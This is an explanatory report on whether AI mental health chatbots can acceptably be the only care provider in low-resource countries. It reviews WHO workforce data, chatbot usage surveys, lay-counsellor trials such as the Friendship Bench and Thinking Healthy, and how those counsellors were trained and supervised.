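# When an AI mental health tool is acceptable as the only provider in low-resource settings

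## What does it mean for an AI tool to be the only provider?

An AI mental health tool is the only provider when it delivers all the care a person receives, with no human contact planned and none realistically within reach. These tools are programs that talk with people, by text or voice, about low mood, worry and other distress, and some also lead users through exercises from psychological treatments. Developers usually present them as an addition to human care, but much of the world has very little human care. Tools become the only provider mostly in low-resource settings, meaning places where trained mental health workers are too few, too far away or too costly for most of the people who need them.

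### The treatment gap

Every few years, the World Health Organization (WHO) surveys health ministries about their countries' mental health services. In the latest survey, reported in *Mental Health Atlas 2024* (2025), the median low-income country had 1.1 specialised mental health workers per 100,000 people, compared with 67.2 in the median high-income country. These figures include psychiatrists, psychologists, mental health nurses, social workers and everyone else in the field.

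| Country income group | Specialised workers per 100,000 people | Psychiatrists per 100,000 people | Government spending on mental health per person (US$) | People with psychosis who used services in the past year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 8% |
| Lower-middle | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 23% |
| Upper-middle | 19.3 | 1.7 | 2.35 | 54% |
| High | 67.2 | 7 | 65.89 | 54% |

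The psychosis column draws on only 22 countries, three of them low-income, so it gives an order of magnitude at best. The worker counts leave out general nurses and doctors in primary care and probably miss some private practitioners, but including them seems unlikely to close a sixtyfold gap. Distance and price reduce access further. Low-income countries have more than a million people for each mental health outpatient facility, and most patients pay 20% or less of the cost of psychological therapy in only about a fifth of these countries.

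The Atlas has no column for depression, because ministries cannot yet tell from their records who receives treatment for it. Santomauro, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Service coverage for major depressive disorder*, used population surveys to estimate how many people with major depression get "minimally adequate" treatment, which means a month of medication with four visits to a doctor, or eight therapy visits with any professional. Under this definition, someone who uses only a chatbot counts as untreated, however often they use it. The share receiving adequate treatment in 2021 was 9.1% worldwide, 27.0% in high-income countries and 2.0% in sub-Saharan Africa. The surveys covered only 31 countries, and the rest were modelled from neighbouring countries and an index of health-care quality, so the figure for any single poor country is uncertain. An older WHO breakdown by income, reported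 by the Bangladeshi news agency UNB, shows a similar gap, with 23% in high-income countries and 3% in low- and lower-middle-income ones.

Santomauro and colleagues cite an estimate that 229 million people, about 3% of the world's population, have major depression. At that rate, a district of 500,000 people has around 15,000 cases, and at the median for low-income countries it has five or six specialised workers. If each worker held five sessions a day, 200 days a year, and saw only people with depression, together they could give eight sessions to about 700 people, or one in twenty of those who have it. This shortage has led to interest in task-sharing, which moves treatment from specialists to less specialised workers with training and supervision, and more recently in software.

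### The conditions and how trials measure them

Most AI mental health tools are built for depression, anxiety and related conditions, known as the common mental disorders. Clinical depression means low mood or loss of interest for most of the day, every day, for at least two weeks, with effects on sleep, appetite, concentration or work. Psychosis, in which people may hear voices or hold fixed false beliefs, and bipolar disorder, in which they swing between depression and mania, usually call for medication and a clinician. Evidence that a chatbot helps with depression does not show that it helps with either of these conditions.

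Trials mostly track symptoms with two short questionnaires, neither of which provides a diagnosis. On the PHQ-9, people report how often in the past two weeks they have had each of nine symptoms of depression. Each answer scores 0 to 3 points, for a total between 0 and 27, and clinicians commonly read 10 or more as suggesting at least moderate depression. The ninth question is about thoughts of death or self-harm, and some studies use the PHQ-8, which leaves it out. The GAD-7 covers anxiety in the same way, with seven questions and a total between 0 and 21.

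Researchers then convert the difference between two groups into an effect size, so that they can compare trials that used different questionnaires. Suppose that after eight weeks the people with a chatbot average 10 on the PHQ-9, the people without one average 12.5, and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread, is 5. Dividing the 2.5-point difference by 5 gives an effect size of 0.5 SD, which researchers by convention call medium. If the chatbot group had averaged 11.5, the effect would be 0.2 SD, or small. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 SD means that about 69% of the chatbot group end up better than the average person in the other group, compared with 50% if the chatbot had no effect. However, the chatbot group still averages 10, so many of its members remain depressed, and the average doesn't show whether anyone got worse.

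### Three kinds of tool

The word "chatbot" covers very different kinds of software. Scripted chatbots choose from replies that people wrote in advance. Woebot, the best known, taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment in which people learn to notice and test the thoughts and habits that keep them distressed. A scripted chatbot cannot generate dangerous advice of its own, but it responds badly to anything its writers did not foresee.

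Purpose-built generative tools use a large language model, which writes a new reply to each message. Their developers train or instruct the model to deliver a particular treatment and usually add checks for signs of danger. People also seek help for distress from general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which use the same technology but were not built for therapy.

In *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, the psychologist John Grohol (2026) argues that purpose-built chatbots have a defined scope, documented safety protocols and clinical oversight, and that general models have none of these. That is too hard on general chatbots, whose makers do train them to respond to talk of suicide. It may also be too kind to specialised ones, since any company can put a therapeutic label on a general model. But Grohol is right that general chatbots lack a defined scope, because nobody has decided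 which condition they treat, how long the treatment lasts, or what counts as failure.

### Four arrangements

The same software can play very different roles in a person's care. For example, a farmer might have a PHQ-9 score of 14, a phone, and no earlier contact with mental health services.

When an AI tool is the only provider, a chatbot might lead a patient through six weeks of exercises without anyone reading her messages or calling her. If she stops replying in the second week, the programme sends a reminder and does nothing else.

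With AI and scheduled human contact, the farmer gets the same exercises plus a ten-minute call each week from a trained helper. The helper asks how the exercises are going, sorts out problems with the phone, and notices if the farmer sounds worse, but does not deliver the therapy.

When AI is used for triage (sorting people for human care), the chatbot asks her the nine questions and puts her on a nurse's list, behind a man who scored 22 and ahead of a student who scored 6. The nurse then treats her.

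When AI helps a human counsellor, the client may never use the software. The client talks to the counsellor, who uses it to prepare for sessions, review them afterwards or train. *Could AI Tools Actually Help Us Feel Better?*, an article by a psychologist in INSEAD Knowledge, describes a training tool that lets therapists practise a treatment for post-traumatic stress on simulated patients and get feedback from an AI supervisor.

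Programmes can combine these. In stepped care, for instance, people might start with AI alone and see a human if they do not improve. The INSEAD Knowledge article describes a different scheme, in which AI first assists therapists, then collaborates under their oversight, and finally works autonomously, advancing only after it has proved safe at the previous stage. That order is sensible for a clinic, but it requires a therapist at the start, which the farmer does not have.

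### By design or by default

Only AI alone formally makes the tool the sole provider, but triage can have the same result in practice. Suppose the chatbot tells the farmer to see a mental health professional, but the nearest one has a seven-month waiting list, works a day's bus ride away, or charges a week's income. The referral is correct, but she gets no care from it. A tool is the only provider *by design* when its developers or funders intend no human contact. It is the only provider *by default* when they intend or at least recommend human contact, but it never happens. The title of a policy brief, *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, refers to the second situation.

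Whether an AI tool is the only provider depends on whether its users can reach the care it refers them to, which the software's terms of use can't show. In allAfrica's *AI Can Open Door to Mental Health Care* (October 2026), the Rwandan clinical psychologist Jean-Pierre Ndagijimana argued that AI should be an "entry" to care and that AI as a "destination" would be very concerning. Rwanda has placed clinical psychologists and mental health nurses at its health centres, so a chatbot there can refer people to them. In a country where only a handful of hospitals offer outpatient care, the same chatbot giving the same advice is a destination. The answer can differ even within one district, because a shopkeeper with a motorbike may be able to reach a clinic that a labourer without one cannot.

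A tool that becomes the only provider by default is probably more dangerous than one designed for that role. A developer who knows that users have no other care has reason to build in check-ups and a plan for users who get worse. One who relies on the sentence "please consult a professional" may have built neither. Some people fit neither case because they could reach a clinic but prefer the chatbot for fear of being seen there. Ndagijimana describes young Rwandans in this position. The remedy for them may be to reduce stigma rather than to improve the chatbot.

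The fair comparison for an AI tool depends on what it replaces. If a ministry closes counselling posts because a chatbot is cheaper, patients lose a service they had, so the chatbot should be compared with the counsellors. Where there was no service before, it should be compared with going untreated. According to the INSEAD Knowledge article, in many cases AI replaces "nothing".

An AI tool that is the only provider replaces no formal care, but it may replace informal support if it draws people away from relatives, friends, neighbours and religious leaders. It could also prolong the lack of formal care. Median government spending on mental health has stayed at about 2% of health budgets since 2017, according to PAHO's *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions*. A finance ministry could easily treat a popular chatbot as a reason to keep it there, and the tool may then be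 why nobody hires a nurse in five years' time. Our World in Data (2026) calls AI tools a starting point where a mental health system barely exists, but no substitute for one that works.

### How many people already use chatbots this way

People in poorer countries are already using AI tools while these questions remain unsettled. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, totaling 202,590 conversations. Over three years, the share of conversations in which users expressed themselves, rather than asking for information or handing over a task, rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in every country. "Expressing" includes much besides distress, so a fifth is a rough upper limit on emotional support, not an estimate of it. The participants were also people who do paid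 piecework online, and two thirds of them were men.

Two surveys give more direct evidence that young people use chatbots for personal or mental health problems. *Designing Mental-Health Chatbots for Indian Adolescents* (2025) reports that 83% of 362 adolescents had used chatbots and 27% had taken personal issues to them; 79% found those conversations helpful. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* reports that nearly half of the young people in China who answered a survey on a social platform had discussed mental health with a chatbot, and attributes the trend to the cost of therapy.

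Worldwide headline figures are higher. *More than 60% people use AI for mental health support* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026) reports a survey in which more than six in ten people sought mental health advice from AI. Such figures depend heavily on how the question is worded and who answers it. A 2026 review, summarised in eMHIC's *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (2026), estimated that about 27% of AI users turn to it for mental health support. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* notes that the underlying studies ranged from 3% to 70%.

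No nationally representative survey seems to have asked people in a low-income country whether they use AI for emotional support. India, Nigeria, Pakistan, Brazil and China are all middle-income. Use may be lower where need is greatest. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven rich countries and found that between 20% and 59% used AI for emotional support, and that users were better educated and better off than non-users. Lack of internet access limits use further. WHO's *World mental health today* (2025) reports that only 27% of people in low-income countries were online in 2024, against 93% in high-income ones. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that many young people with internet access in middle-income countries already talk to general chatbots about their troubles, and that an unknown number of them have nobody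 else to turn to.

### Three standards

Whether an AI tool is acceptable as the only provider depends on three standards. The effectiveness standard covers how much it must help, for whom, and compared with what. The escalation standard covers what happens when a user is in danger or doesn't improve, especially who takes over. The oversight standard covers who reviews the tool's work, who can correct or stop it, and who is accountable if it causes harm.

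Existing proposals for referral, testing and oversight tend to assume a working health system. The INSEAD Knowledge article, for example, proposes that a chatbot detect suicidal thinking and refer the person to human care, that researchers test it against existing treatments as well as against no treatment, and that therapists oversee it until it has proved safe. Our farmer's district may have no existing treatment to test against and no therapist to oversee the chatbot. Referral may also be difficult, since none of the 17 low-income countries that answered WHO's questions about suicide prevention for the Atlas reported having a programme.

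## What did trials of lay counsellors show?

For more than twenty years, researchers in poor countries have trained lay counsellors, people without a professional mental health qualification, to deliver a specific psychological treatment. These counsellors are the nearest precedent for AI tools, because health ministries had to decide whether a non-specialist was good enough where specialists were missing. Most trials favoured the counsellors, though the benefit varies more than the best-known results suggest, and the counsellors usually had someone they could ask for help.

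### From emergency measure to standard advice

Task-sharing in mental health grew partly out of disaster relief. *Mental health interventions by lay counsellors* (Connolly, Vanchu-Orosco and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2003 WHO meeting on the lack of care after disasters and wars, where participants urged countries to make the most of people already living in the community. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee, which coordinates humanitarian organisations, then recommended that trained community members provide a first tier of help and refer people to professionals if they needed more. By 2018, the Lancet Commission on Global Mental Health was describing a general shift away from relying on a single group of experts.

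For some of that time, the advice went further than the evidence supported. *Roles and effectiveness of lay community health workers*, a review of prevention work with searches up to June 2013, covers only 15 studies. Thirteen were small, and the reviewers judged all 15 to have an unclear or high risk of bias. Van Ginneken, Chin, Lim and colleagues (2021) included 95 trials from 30 low- and middle-income countries in *Primary-level worker interventions for the care of people living with mental disorders*, their updated review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. Of those trials, 72 were new since 2013. Even so, Cochrane's summary for the public, *The effects of primary-level workers on people with mental disorders and distress*, says only that trained workers "may be able to help" and that more evidence is needed.

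### Six trials

In most of these trials, the comparison group received enhanced usual care, meaning ordinary local care plus a small addition such as information or a referral.

| Treatment, place and year | Participants | Comparison group | Outcome: treatment group against comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group interpersonal therapy, rural Uganda, 2003 | 248 adults in 30 villages | No added treatment | Major depression after 16 weeks: 6.5% against 54.7% |
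| Thinking Healthy, rural Pakistan, 2008 | 903 women with depression around childbirth | As many home visits, from workers without the training | Major depression six months after the birth: 23% against 53% |
| Friendship Bench, Harare, 2016 | 573 clinic patients | Enhanced usual care | PHQ-9 of 11 or more at six months: 13.7% against 49.9% |
| Problem Management Plus, Peshawar, 2016 | 346 adults | Enhanced usual care | Average depression score (0 to 21) at three months: 6.3 against 9.3 |
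| Healthy Activity Programme, Goa, 2017 | 495 primary care patients with a PHQ-9 above 14 | Enhanced usual care | PHQ-9 below 10 at three months: 64% against 39% |
| Psychosocial counselling, rural Nepal, 2019 | 287 health-post patients | Enhanced usual care | Depression score at least halved at six months: 81.4% against 42.5% |

In the Uganda trial, Paul Bolton and colleagues had local people lead weekly 90-minute groups. Members connected their low mood to a death, a quarrel or a change in their lives, and worked on that together. The comparison villages got nothing extra, so part of the effect may come from sixteen weeks of company. The effect was still present six months after the groups ended, when 11.7% of the treated villagers had major depression, compared with 54.9% of those in the comparison villages.

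In the Thinking Healthy trial, Atif Rahman and colleagues trained the health workers who already visit homes in rural Pakistan to use exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy with depressed mothers. The 30-point gap in depression was still there a year after the birth, when 27% of mothers visited by trained workers were depressed, compared with 59% in the comparison areas. Because health workers in the comparison areas made just as many visits without this training, the gap probably comes from what the trained workers did during the visits, not from their company. This matters for software, which can deliver exercises more easily than it can provide company.

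The Friendship Bench trial had the most striking results. Chibanda, Weiss and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of a primary care-based psychological intervention*, randomly assigned 24 clinics in Harare to the programme or to enhanced usual care. The counsellors were women with an average age of 53 and about ten years of schooling, whom the city already employed as health workers. Each sat with a patient on a bench outside the clinic for up to six sessions of problem-solving therapy. The patient listed her problems, such as unemployment or violence at home, chose one, thought of a workable solution and agreed on a plan. At the next session, they reviewed how it had gone. After four sessions, she could also join a group of former patients who talked while crocheting bags to sell.

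Six months later, the average PHQ-9 score was 4.5 among Friendship Bench patients and 11.0 in the comparison group. About 13% of each group had reported suicidal thoughts at the start, compared with 2.3% of Friendship Bench patients and 12.3% of the comparison group at six months. However, the interviewers were not supposed to know which clinics had the programme, and they could have worked it out by seeing a bench outside. The trial also could not separate the effects of the therapy from those of the crochet group, and follow-up stopped at six months.

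WHO developed Problem Management Plus, a broader programme, for communities hit by adversity. In five weekly sessions, a helper teaches people to manage stress, solve practical problems, get active again and draw on friends and family. The helper does not first decide whether they have depression or anxiety. In a trial in Peshawar, the programme reduced both depression and anxiety.

The Healthy Activity Programme consists of six to eight sessions of behavioural activation, a treatment that gets depressed people back into activities they have dropped. According to *Community Interventions to Promote Mental Health and Social Equity*, the Goa trial was the first in a low- or middle-income country to test a psychological treatment delivered by lay workers for moderate to severe depression in primary care. Its result strongly suggests that lay counsellors can treat more than mild cases.

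*Effectiveness of non-medical health worker-led counselling on psychological distress* (Markkula, Lehti and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in Nepal that assigned patients at two rural health posts to five weekly counselling sessions or to enhanced usual care. The sessions combined problem-solving and emotional support with breathing exercises and relaxation, which many Nepalis already use against stress. At six months, average scores on the Beck Depression Inventory, which runs from 0 to 63, were 6.6 with counselling and 14.0 without, a difference of 0.72 SD. The response rates in the table are based on raw counts, and the researchers' statistical model gives similar rates of 80.5% with counselling and 41.1% without. These counsellors were more experienced than the word "lay" suggests, since they had six months of training and the job required at least three years' experience in counselling.

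### Why the pooled estimates differ

Several research teams have combined such trials into average effects, and their estimates run from small to medium.

| Review | What it pooled | Trials | People | Effect (SD) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connolly and colleagues | Lay counsellors, all conditions | 20 | 5,612 | 0.62 |
| van Ginneken and colleagues | Lay workers, common mental disorders in adults | 4 | 798 | 0.59 |
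| van Ginneken and colleagues | Lay workers, depression in humanitarian settings | 5 | 1,986 | 0.36 |
| van Ginneken and colleagues | Lay workers, depression around childbirth | 5 | 1,989 | 0.26 |
| Karyotaki and colleagues | Non-specialists, depression, published averages | 13 | 4,412 | 0.48 |
| Karyotaki and colleagues | Non-specialists, depression, individual patient records | 11 | 4,145 | 0.32 |

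The largest figure comes mostly from studies of trauma. Of the 19 studies that Connolly and colleagues included (one reported two trials), 13 measured post-traumatic stress and 11 compared counselling with a waiting list. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which tends to make the treatment look more effective than it is. Three trials tested thought field therapy, a contested technique in which people tap points on the body while thinking about the trauma. The effects after a single session were 0.78, 1.35 and 1.82 SD, larger than most established therapies achieve in months. One reviewer had worked on two of the included studies but took no part in assessing them.

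The plain average effect in the five trials in the review that measured depression or anxiety is about 0.43 SD. The pooled effect for all 20 trials also drops, to 0.41, when large trials are given more weight, because they tended to show smaller effects.

For adults with common mental disorders, van Ginneken and colleagues drew on only four small trials of lay-led treatment, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 1.01 SD. They write that lay workers "may" reduce symptoms, which is their wording for low-certainty evidence. The evidence on depression around childbirth is more certain, so they write "probably", but the estimated effect is less than half as large.

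In *Association of Task-Shared Psychological Interventions with Depression Outcomes*, Karyotaki, Araya and colleagues (2022) asked the research teams behind 13 depression trials for every participant's records and got them from 11. With these, they could put everyone on the PHQ-9 scale, adjust for how depressed people were at the start, and estimate results for those who had dropped out. The effect was 0.32 SD, or about two points on the PHQ-9. They got 0.48 SD when they used the published averages of all 13 trials. One of the two trials without records was the Uganda study, whose data had been lost. Its unusually large effect may explain part of the gap, but a statistical comparison of the trials with and without records found no clear difference.

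For depression, 0.32 SD is the most trustworthy of these figures, but it may underestimate the benefit for people who would otherwise get no care. Most of the 11 trials gave their comparison groups enhanced usual care or HIV counselling, and Karyotaki and colleagues suspect that this was more than such patients would normally receive.

Neither this pool nor that of Connolly and colleagues includes the Friendship Bench trial or the one in rural Nepal. Connolly and colleagues excluded counsellors who already worked for a health service. Karyotaki and colleagues accepted only trials that had recruited people specifically for depression, while these two used a questionnaire on general distress. The averages therefore leave out some of the best results. It is less clear why those results are so good. Tong, Miguel and colleagues (2023) note in *Psychotherapy for adult depression in low- and middle-income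 countries* that earlier reviews found larger effects of therapy in non-Western trials than in Western ones, but that the reason is not settled.

In the individual records, 75.4% of people with a non-specialist counsellor at least halved their depression score, compared with 59% of those without one. Counsellors need to treat seven people for one more to improve that much, which Karyotaki and colleagues consider similar to common antidepressants. Across both groups, the average PHQ-9 score fell from 14.3 to 5.3 within a few months. Depression often lifts by itself, and people tend to join trials when they feel worst, so many improve without a counsellor. If a chatbot's maker reports a nine-point drop in users' scores without a comparison group, the chatbot may have had no effect.

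Effects also vary widely around the average. Karyotaki and colleagues estimate that the effect of a new programme of this kind could fall between −0.12 and 0.76 SD, so a ministry that sets one up might get a large benefit or none.

### Failures and fading effects

Some trials found almost no effect. In the AFFIRM trial in South Africa, health workers at antenatal clinics offered 216 depressed pregnant women a mix of behavioural activation and problem-solving, while 209 others got enhanced usual care. The effect in the pooled records was 0.17 SD, and the margin of error just includes zero. The Healthy Activity Programme in Goa had much the same components, but its effect was 0.56 SD.

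After Thinking Healthy succeeded with health workers, researchers tested it with peers, who were mothers from the same community with training and supervision but no health-care job. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of the peer-delivered Thinking Healthy Programme* sets out the plan for two trials, one around Rawalpindi in Pakistan and one in Goa. In the records that Karyotaki and colleagues pooled, the programme had an effect of 0.58 SD when the original health workers delivered it, but only 0.08 with peers in Pakistan and 0.12 with peers in Goa. The trials differ in other ways too, including how they selected women and what the comparison groups received, so the peers may not be the whole reason. Even so, a treatment that works with one kind of provider can lose most of its measured effect with a cheaper one. This result weakens the argument that a chatbot must work because it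 teaches the same exercises as a proven programme.

The setting can matter as much as the provider. An earlier trial in Goa, which Connolly and colleagues count as two trials, placed lay counsellors in public and private clinics. In the public clinics, the effect was 0.33 SD. In the private clinics, the comparison patients did slightly better than those with a counsellor, perhaps because their family doctors were already looking after them reasonably well. The patient's age matters too. From three trials with 1,092 participants, van Ginneken and colleagues found that lay-led treatment probably makes little or no difference to depression in children. This is a concern for AI tools because many of their users are young.

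Few trials followed patients for long, and those that did had mixed results. In Uganda the benefit held for six months after the groups ended. In Goa, patients of the Healthy Activity Programme kept their gains for a year, but the comparison group gradually improved, narrowing the gap on the Beck Depression Inventory from 7.6 points at three months to 4.5 at twelve. A faster recovery is still valuable to a person who would otherwise have spent those months depressed.

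*The Comparative Impact of Cash Transfers and a Psychotherapy Program* (Haushofer et al., 2020), one of the largest trials, tested Problem Management Plus and cash grants among 5,756 people in rural Kenya. A year later, the cash had improved psychological wellbeing, but the therapy had made no measurable difference, even among people who had been distressed at the start. The researchers did not measure wellbeing soon after the sessions, so the therapy may have helped at first or not at all.

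There is little good evidence about lay counselling outside trials. In 2016, Chibanda and colleagues wrote that several treatments by lay workers had succeeded in Africa but that nobody had scaled any of them up. Connolly and colleagues cite interviews from South Africa, where lay counsellors often strayed from the treatment because they lacked formal supervision, standard training and a clear role. Some also had irregular pay and managers who saw little point in counselling. Software would at least follow its programme consistently and need no wages.

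### Swapping one provider for another

All the trials so far compared lay counsellors with little or no treatment, so they don't show whether patients do worse with a lay counsellor than with a specialist. Finding out requires a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than an established one by more than a margin set in advance.

Singla, Silver and colleagues ran such a trial, called SUMMIT, in the United States and Canada (*Task-sharing and telemedicine delivery of psychotherapy to treat perinatal depression*, 2025). They offered 1,230 pregnant women and new mothers weekly behavioural activation, using a manual they had adapted from the Healthy Activity Programme in Goa. They randomly assigned each woman to a specialist with at least five years' experience of psychotherapy or a non-specialist with none, and to sessions in person or by video. The non-specialists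 were nurses, midwives and doulas (who support women through pregnancy and birth) (University of Toronto, *Nurses, midwives can deliver effective therapy to pregnant and postpartum individuals*, 2025).

After three months, average scores on a 30-point scale of perinatal depression had fallen from almost 16 to 9.3 with non-specialists and 8.9 with specialists. The difference was within the trial's non-inferiority margin, and video sessions worked about as well as in-person ones. Women who started with severe depression did not clearly do better with a specialist either. The non-specialists followed the manual more closely than the specialists, perhaps because they had more structured supervision and fewer habits of their own. At the outset, 61% of the women preferred a specialist and only 2% a non-specialist, but the two treatment groups were equally satisfied with their care.

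SUMMIT is strong evidence that a specialist's qualifications add little to this treatment, but weaker evidence about what would happen in a village without a clinic. The women were patients of well-staffed hospitals, 70% had a university degree, and almost a quarter were taking psychiatric medication. The trial also had no untreated group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from therapy. Singla and colleagues point out that women who attended at least one session scored about two points lower at the end than women who attended none, but those who attended none may have differed in many other ways.

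A trial in rural Pakistan comes closer to the question about AI, because it used software to deliver the therapy itself. *Technology-assisted cognitive-behavioral therapy for perinatal depression delivered by lived-experience peers* (Rahman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) compared peers who carried a tablet with health workers who delivered standard Thinking Healthy. According to *Cost-effectiveness of a technology-assisted peer-delivered perinatal mental health intervention in Pakistan*, the trial covered 70 clusters of villages and enrolled pregnant women whom a structured interview had identified as having major depression. Each woman was due eight home visits. On peer visits, the tablet presented the cognitive behavioural exercises as stories with animated therapists, clients and villagers, while the peer concentrated on empathy and support.

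*Effectiveness of psychological interventions for reducing depressive symptoms*, a review of 11 trials with 4,809 women, reports that peers with digital support achieved remission rates similar to or higher than those of health workers. In the earlier Pakistani trial, peers without a tablet did only slightly better than enhanced usual care. The software may well explain the difference, although nobody has directly compared peers with and without it.

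This result supports the claim that software can take over the technical part of a treatment when a person sits beside the patient and does the rest. Women in both groups got eight visits from a person, and no group received the tablet alone, so the trial does not show how much the visits contributed. The app also followed a fixed course of stories that its makers had written with local people, so the result does not establish whether a chatbot that composes its own replies can be trusted.

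### Whom the trials left out

These trials excluded the people their researchers considered most at risk. In Harare, Chibanda and colleagues excluded anyone who was intoxicated or already in psychiatric care, or who had suicidal intent, current psychosis, dementia or end-stage AIDS. They sent those excluded on psychiatric grounds to a hospital. They accepted patients with suicidal thoughts if further assessment found no intent to act on them. Another 40 people could not take part because they had no working phone, and an AI tool would miss such people too.

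Markkula and colleagues also excluded people with psychotic symptoms or suicidality and arranged for them to see a psychiatrist if necessary. They turned away seven people for psychotic symptoms and nobody for suicidality, which they assessed by asking whether people often thought a lot about death. In Harare, about one participant in eight reported suicidal thoughts. It seems more likely that the question failed to detect suicidal thoughts in Nepal than that none of the several hundred distressed patients there had them. If trained interviewers can miss suicidal thoughts face to face, a programme can't be assumed safe for suicidal patients just because its screening found none.

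In the records that Karyotaki and colleagues pooled, people with suicidal thoughts who did get into trials benefited at least as much as other participants, and the severity of people's depression made no clear difference to how much they benefited. Van Ginneken and colleagues conclude, with low certainty, that lay-led treatment may reduce suicidal thoughts and attempts. These findings don't extend to psychosis or bipolar disorder. For severe mental illness, van Ginneken and colleagues rate the effect of lay workers on symptoms as uncertain.

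The participants were also unusual in less obvious ways. Ten of the 11 trials in the individual-records pool recruited through clinics, so they missed people who never go to one, and more than half of the participants were pregnant women or new mothers. In the Friendship Bench trial, 86% were women. Karyotaki and colleagues also excluded self-help programmes and telephone therapy because the format is different. Their estimate of 0.32 SD is for people who met a counsellor face to face, and can't simply be applied to a program on a phone.

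Most importantly, the counsellors had backup. Under the plan for the Harare trial, *The Friendship Bench programme* (Chibanda, Bowers and colleagues, 2015), any patient in the programme who scored 20 or more on the PHQ-9 was to see a clinical psychologist, and a counsellor who was worried about suicide could reach a supervisor at once, in the clinic or by phone. During the trial, hospitals prescribed an antidepressant to 15 of the Friendship Bench patients. None of these trials tested how the counsellors would manage without that backup.

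## How were lay counsellors selected, trained and supervised?

Besides giving lay counsellors an emergency contact, programmes selected them with some care, trained them for days or weeks, often tested them before they saw patients, and kept reviewing their work afterwards. The trials evaluated this whole system, so a ministry that gives volunteers only a manual should not expect the same results.

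### Selection and training

The Healthy Activity Programme in Goa followed a fairly typical sequence. According to its trial plan, *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of lay counsellor-delivered psychological treatments*, the researchers advertised in newspapers for adults who had finished high school, had no professional mental health training and wanted to help people with mental health problems. They picked trainees by interview and role play and taught them for three weeks. Those who then passed a test of role plays and multiple-choice questions treated patients in a pilot study.

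Twelve community health workers took a five-day course for the AFFIRM trial in Khayelitsha, Cape Town, and the researchers selected six as counsellors. Munodawafa, Lund and Schneider (2017) report in *A process evaluation exploring the lay counsellor experience* that the researchers chose those who understood the material best and showed empathy in role plays.

*'Opening up the mind'* (Abas, Bowers and colleagues, 2016) describes community gatherings in Harare where church leaders, police, headmasters and others appoint the health workers who staff the Friendship Bench. Most of these women had lived nearby for at least 15 years. Of the 15 working on the bench in the Mbare district in 2010, 14 were still there four years later, and the other had died.

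Initial training is often short. *The experiences of lay health workers trained in task-shifting psychological interventions* (Shahmalak, Blakemore and colleagues, 2019) covers ten studies, in which courses lasted from two days to several months. The table below compares the Goa and Khayelitsha programmes with three others. *Task Sharing or Task Dumping* (Jacobs, Myers and colleagues, 2020) describes Project MIND, in South African clinics. *Piloting competency assessments for an evidence-based brief psychological intervention* (Hemmo, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss version of Problem Management Plus for Syrian refugees. *Training and supervision of lay mental health workers in community-based interventions* (Kasujja, Asiimwe and colleagues, 2026) is a review that includes a Ugandan programme for people with HIV and depression.

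| Programme | Initial training | Before working with ordinary clients | Later supervision | Checks on real sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy Activity Programme, Goa | Three weeks, shared with a treatment for harmful drinking | Competence test, then supervised pilot patients | Weekly, individual and group | Rated audio recordings |
| AFFIRM, Khayelitsha | Five days | Selection of six out of twelve trainees | Two to three hours a week in a group, 30 minutes a month alone | Supervisor sat in on early sessions and listened to recordings |
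| Project MIND, Western Cape | 40 hours, with a booster a month later | Role plays scored on a checklist | Up to an hour a week, alone | Supervisor scored recordings before the weekly meeting |
| Problem Management Plus, Switzerland | Eight days | Two practice clients under close supervision | Regular | Role-play test after about 18 months |
| Group support psychotherapy, Uganda | Five days | Supervised pilot sessions | Review of a feedback form after each session | Supervisor observed three or four sessions per worker |

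Supervision took more time than the initial course. In Khayelitsha it ran for more than two years, and even at two hours a week that is over 200 hours, about five times the length of the workshop.

### The apprenticeship model

In *Building capacity in mental health interventions in low resource countries*, Murray, Dorsey and colleagues (2011) call short courses with little follow-up "train and hope". They argue that these courses change what people know but not how they treat clients. They propose an apprenticeship instead, which they had used with more than 100 counsellors in 12 countries. Paul Bolton and Atif Rahman, who led the Uganda and Thinking Healthy trials, are co-authors, so the model is probably a fair guide to how the counsellors in those trials learned.

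The training model has three levels. A trainer, usually from abroad, is an expert in the treatment. Local supervisors learn the treatment and how to supervise it, and counsellors deliver it. In the initial course, every half hour of lecture is followed by about an hour of role play with coaching. One or two weeks after the course, the supervisors start practice groups, and the trainer coaches the supervisors in a weekly call. Supervisors have to report exactly what each person said in a role play, because the trainer can't learn anything from a summary such as "the role play went well".

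Each counsellor then takes one or two pilot clients. Supervisors start their own pilot client a week or two earlier, so they meet the difficulties first. At first, supervisors mostly pass on the trainer's advice, and later they give their own. At a minimum, counsellors fill in a form after each session on what they covered, what homework they set and whether the client was safe. In many projects, they also go through 10 to 15 symptoms with the client at each session, and the supervisor uses the answers to decide whether to repeat a step or move on.

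A case from Zambia shows what supervision can add to a manual. A counsellor could not change a client's belief that she was worthless. The supervisor asked the counsellor to describe the session, noticed how often the client had mentioned her faith, and suggested asking the client what God would say about that belief. After discussing the question, the supervisor and trainer agreed that it was consistent with the treatment.

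The model also requires a local specialist for emergencies such as a risk of suicide, homicide or child abuse. In southern Iraq, the supervisors were physicians or psychiatrists. Zambia had too few specialists for that, so the programme arranged access to one through other organisations, such as a hospital and a university psychology department.

### Peer supervision in Goa

Expert supervision is limited by the same shortage of experts that made lay counsellors necessary. *Improving the scalability of psychological treatments in developing countries* calls experts the gold standard for judging a counsellor's work, but notes how few there are. Counsellors could assess themselves instead, but Murray and colleagues point out that in Western studies, counsellors' own reports of their sessions agreed poorly with objective ratings.

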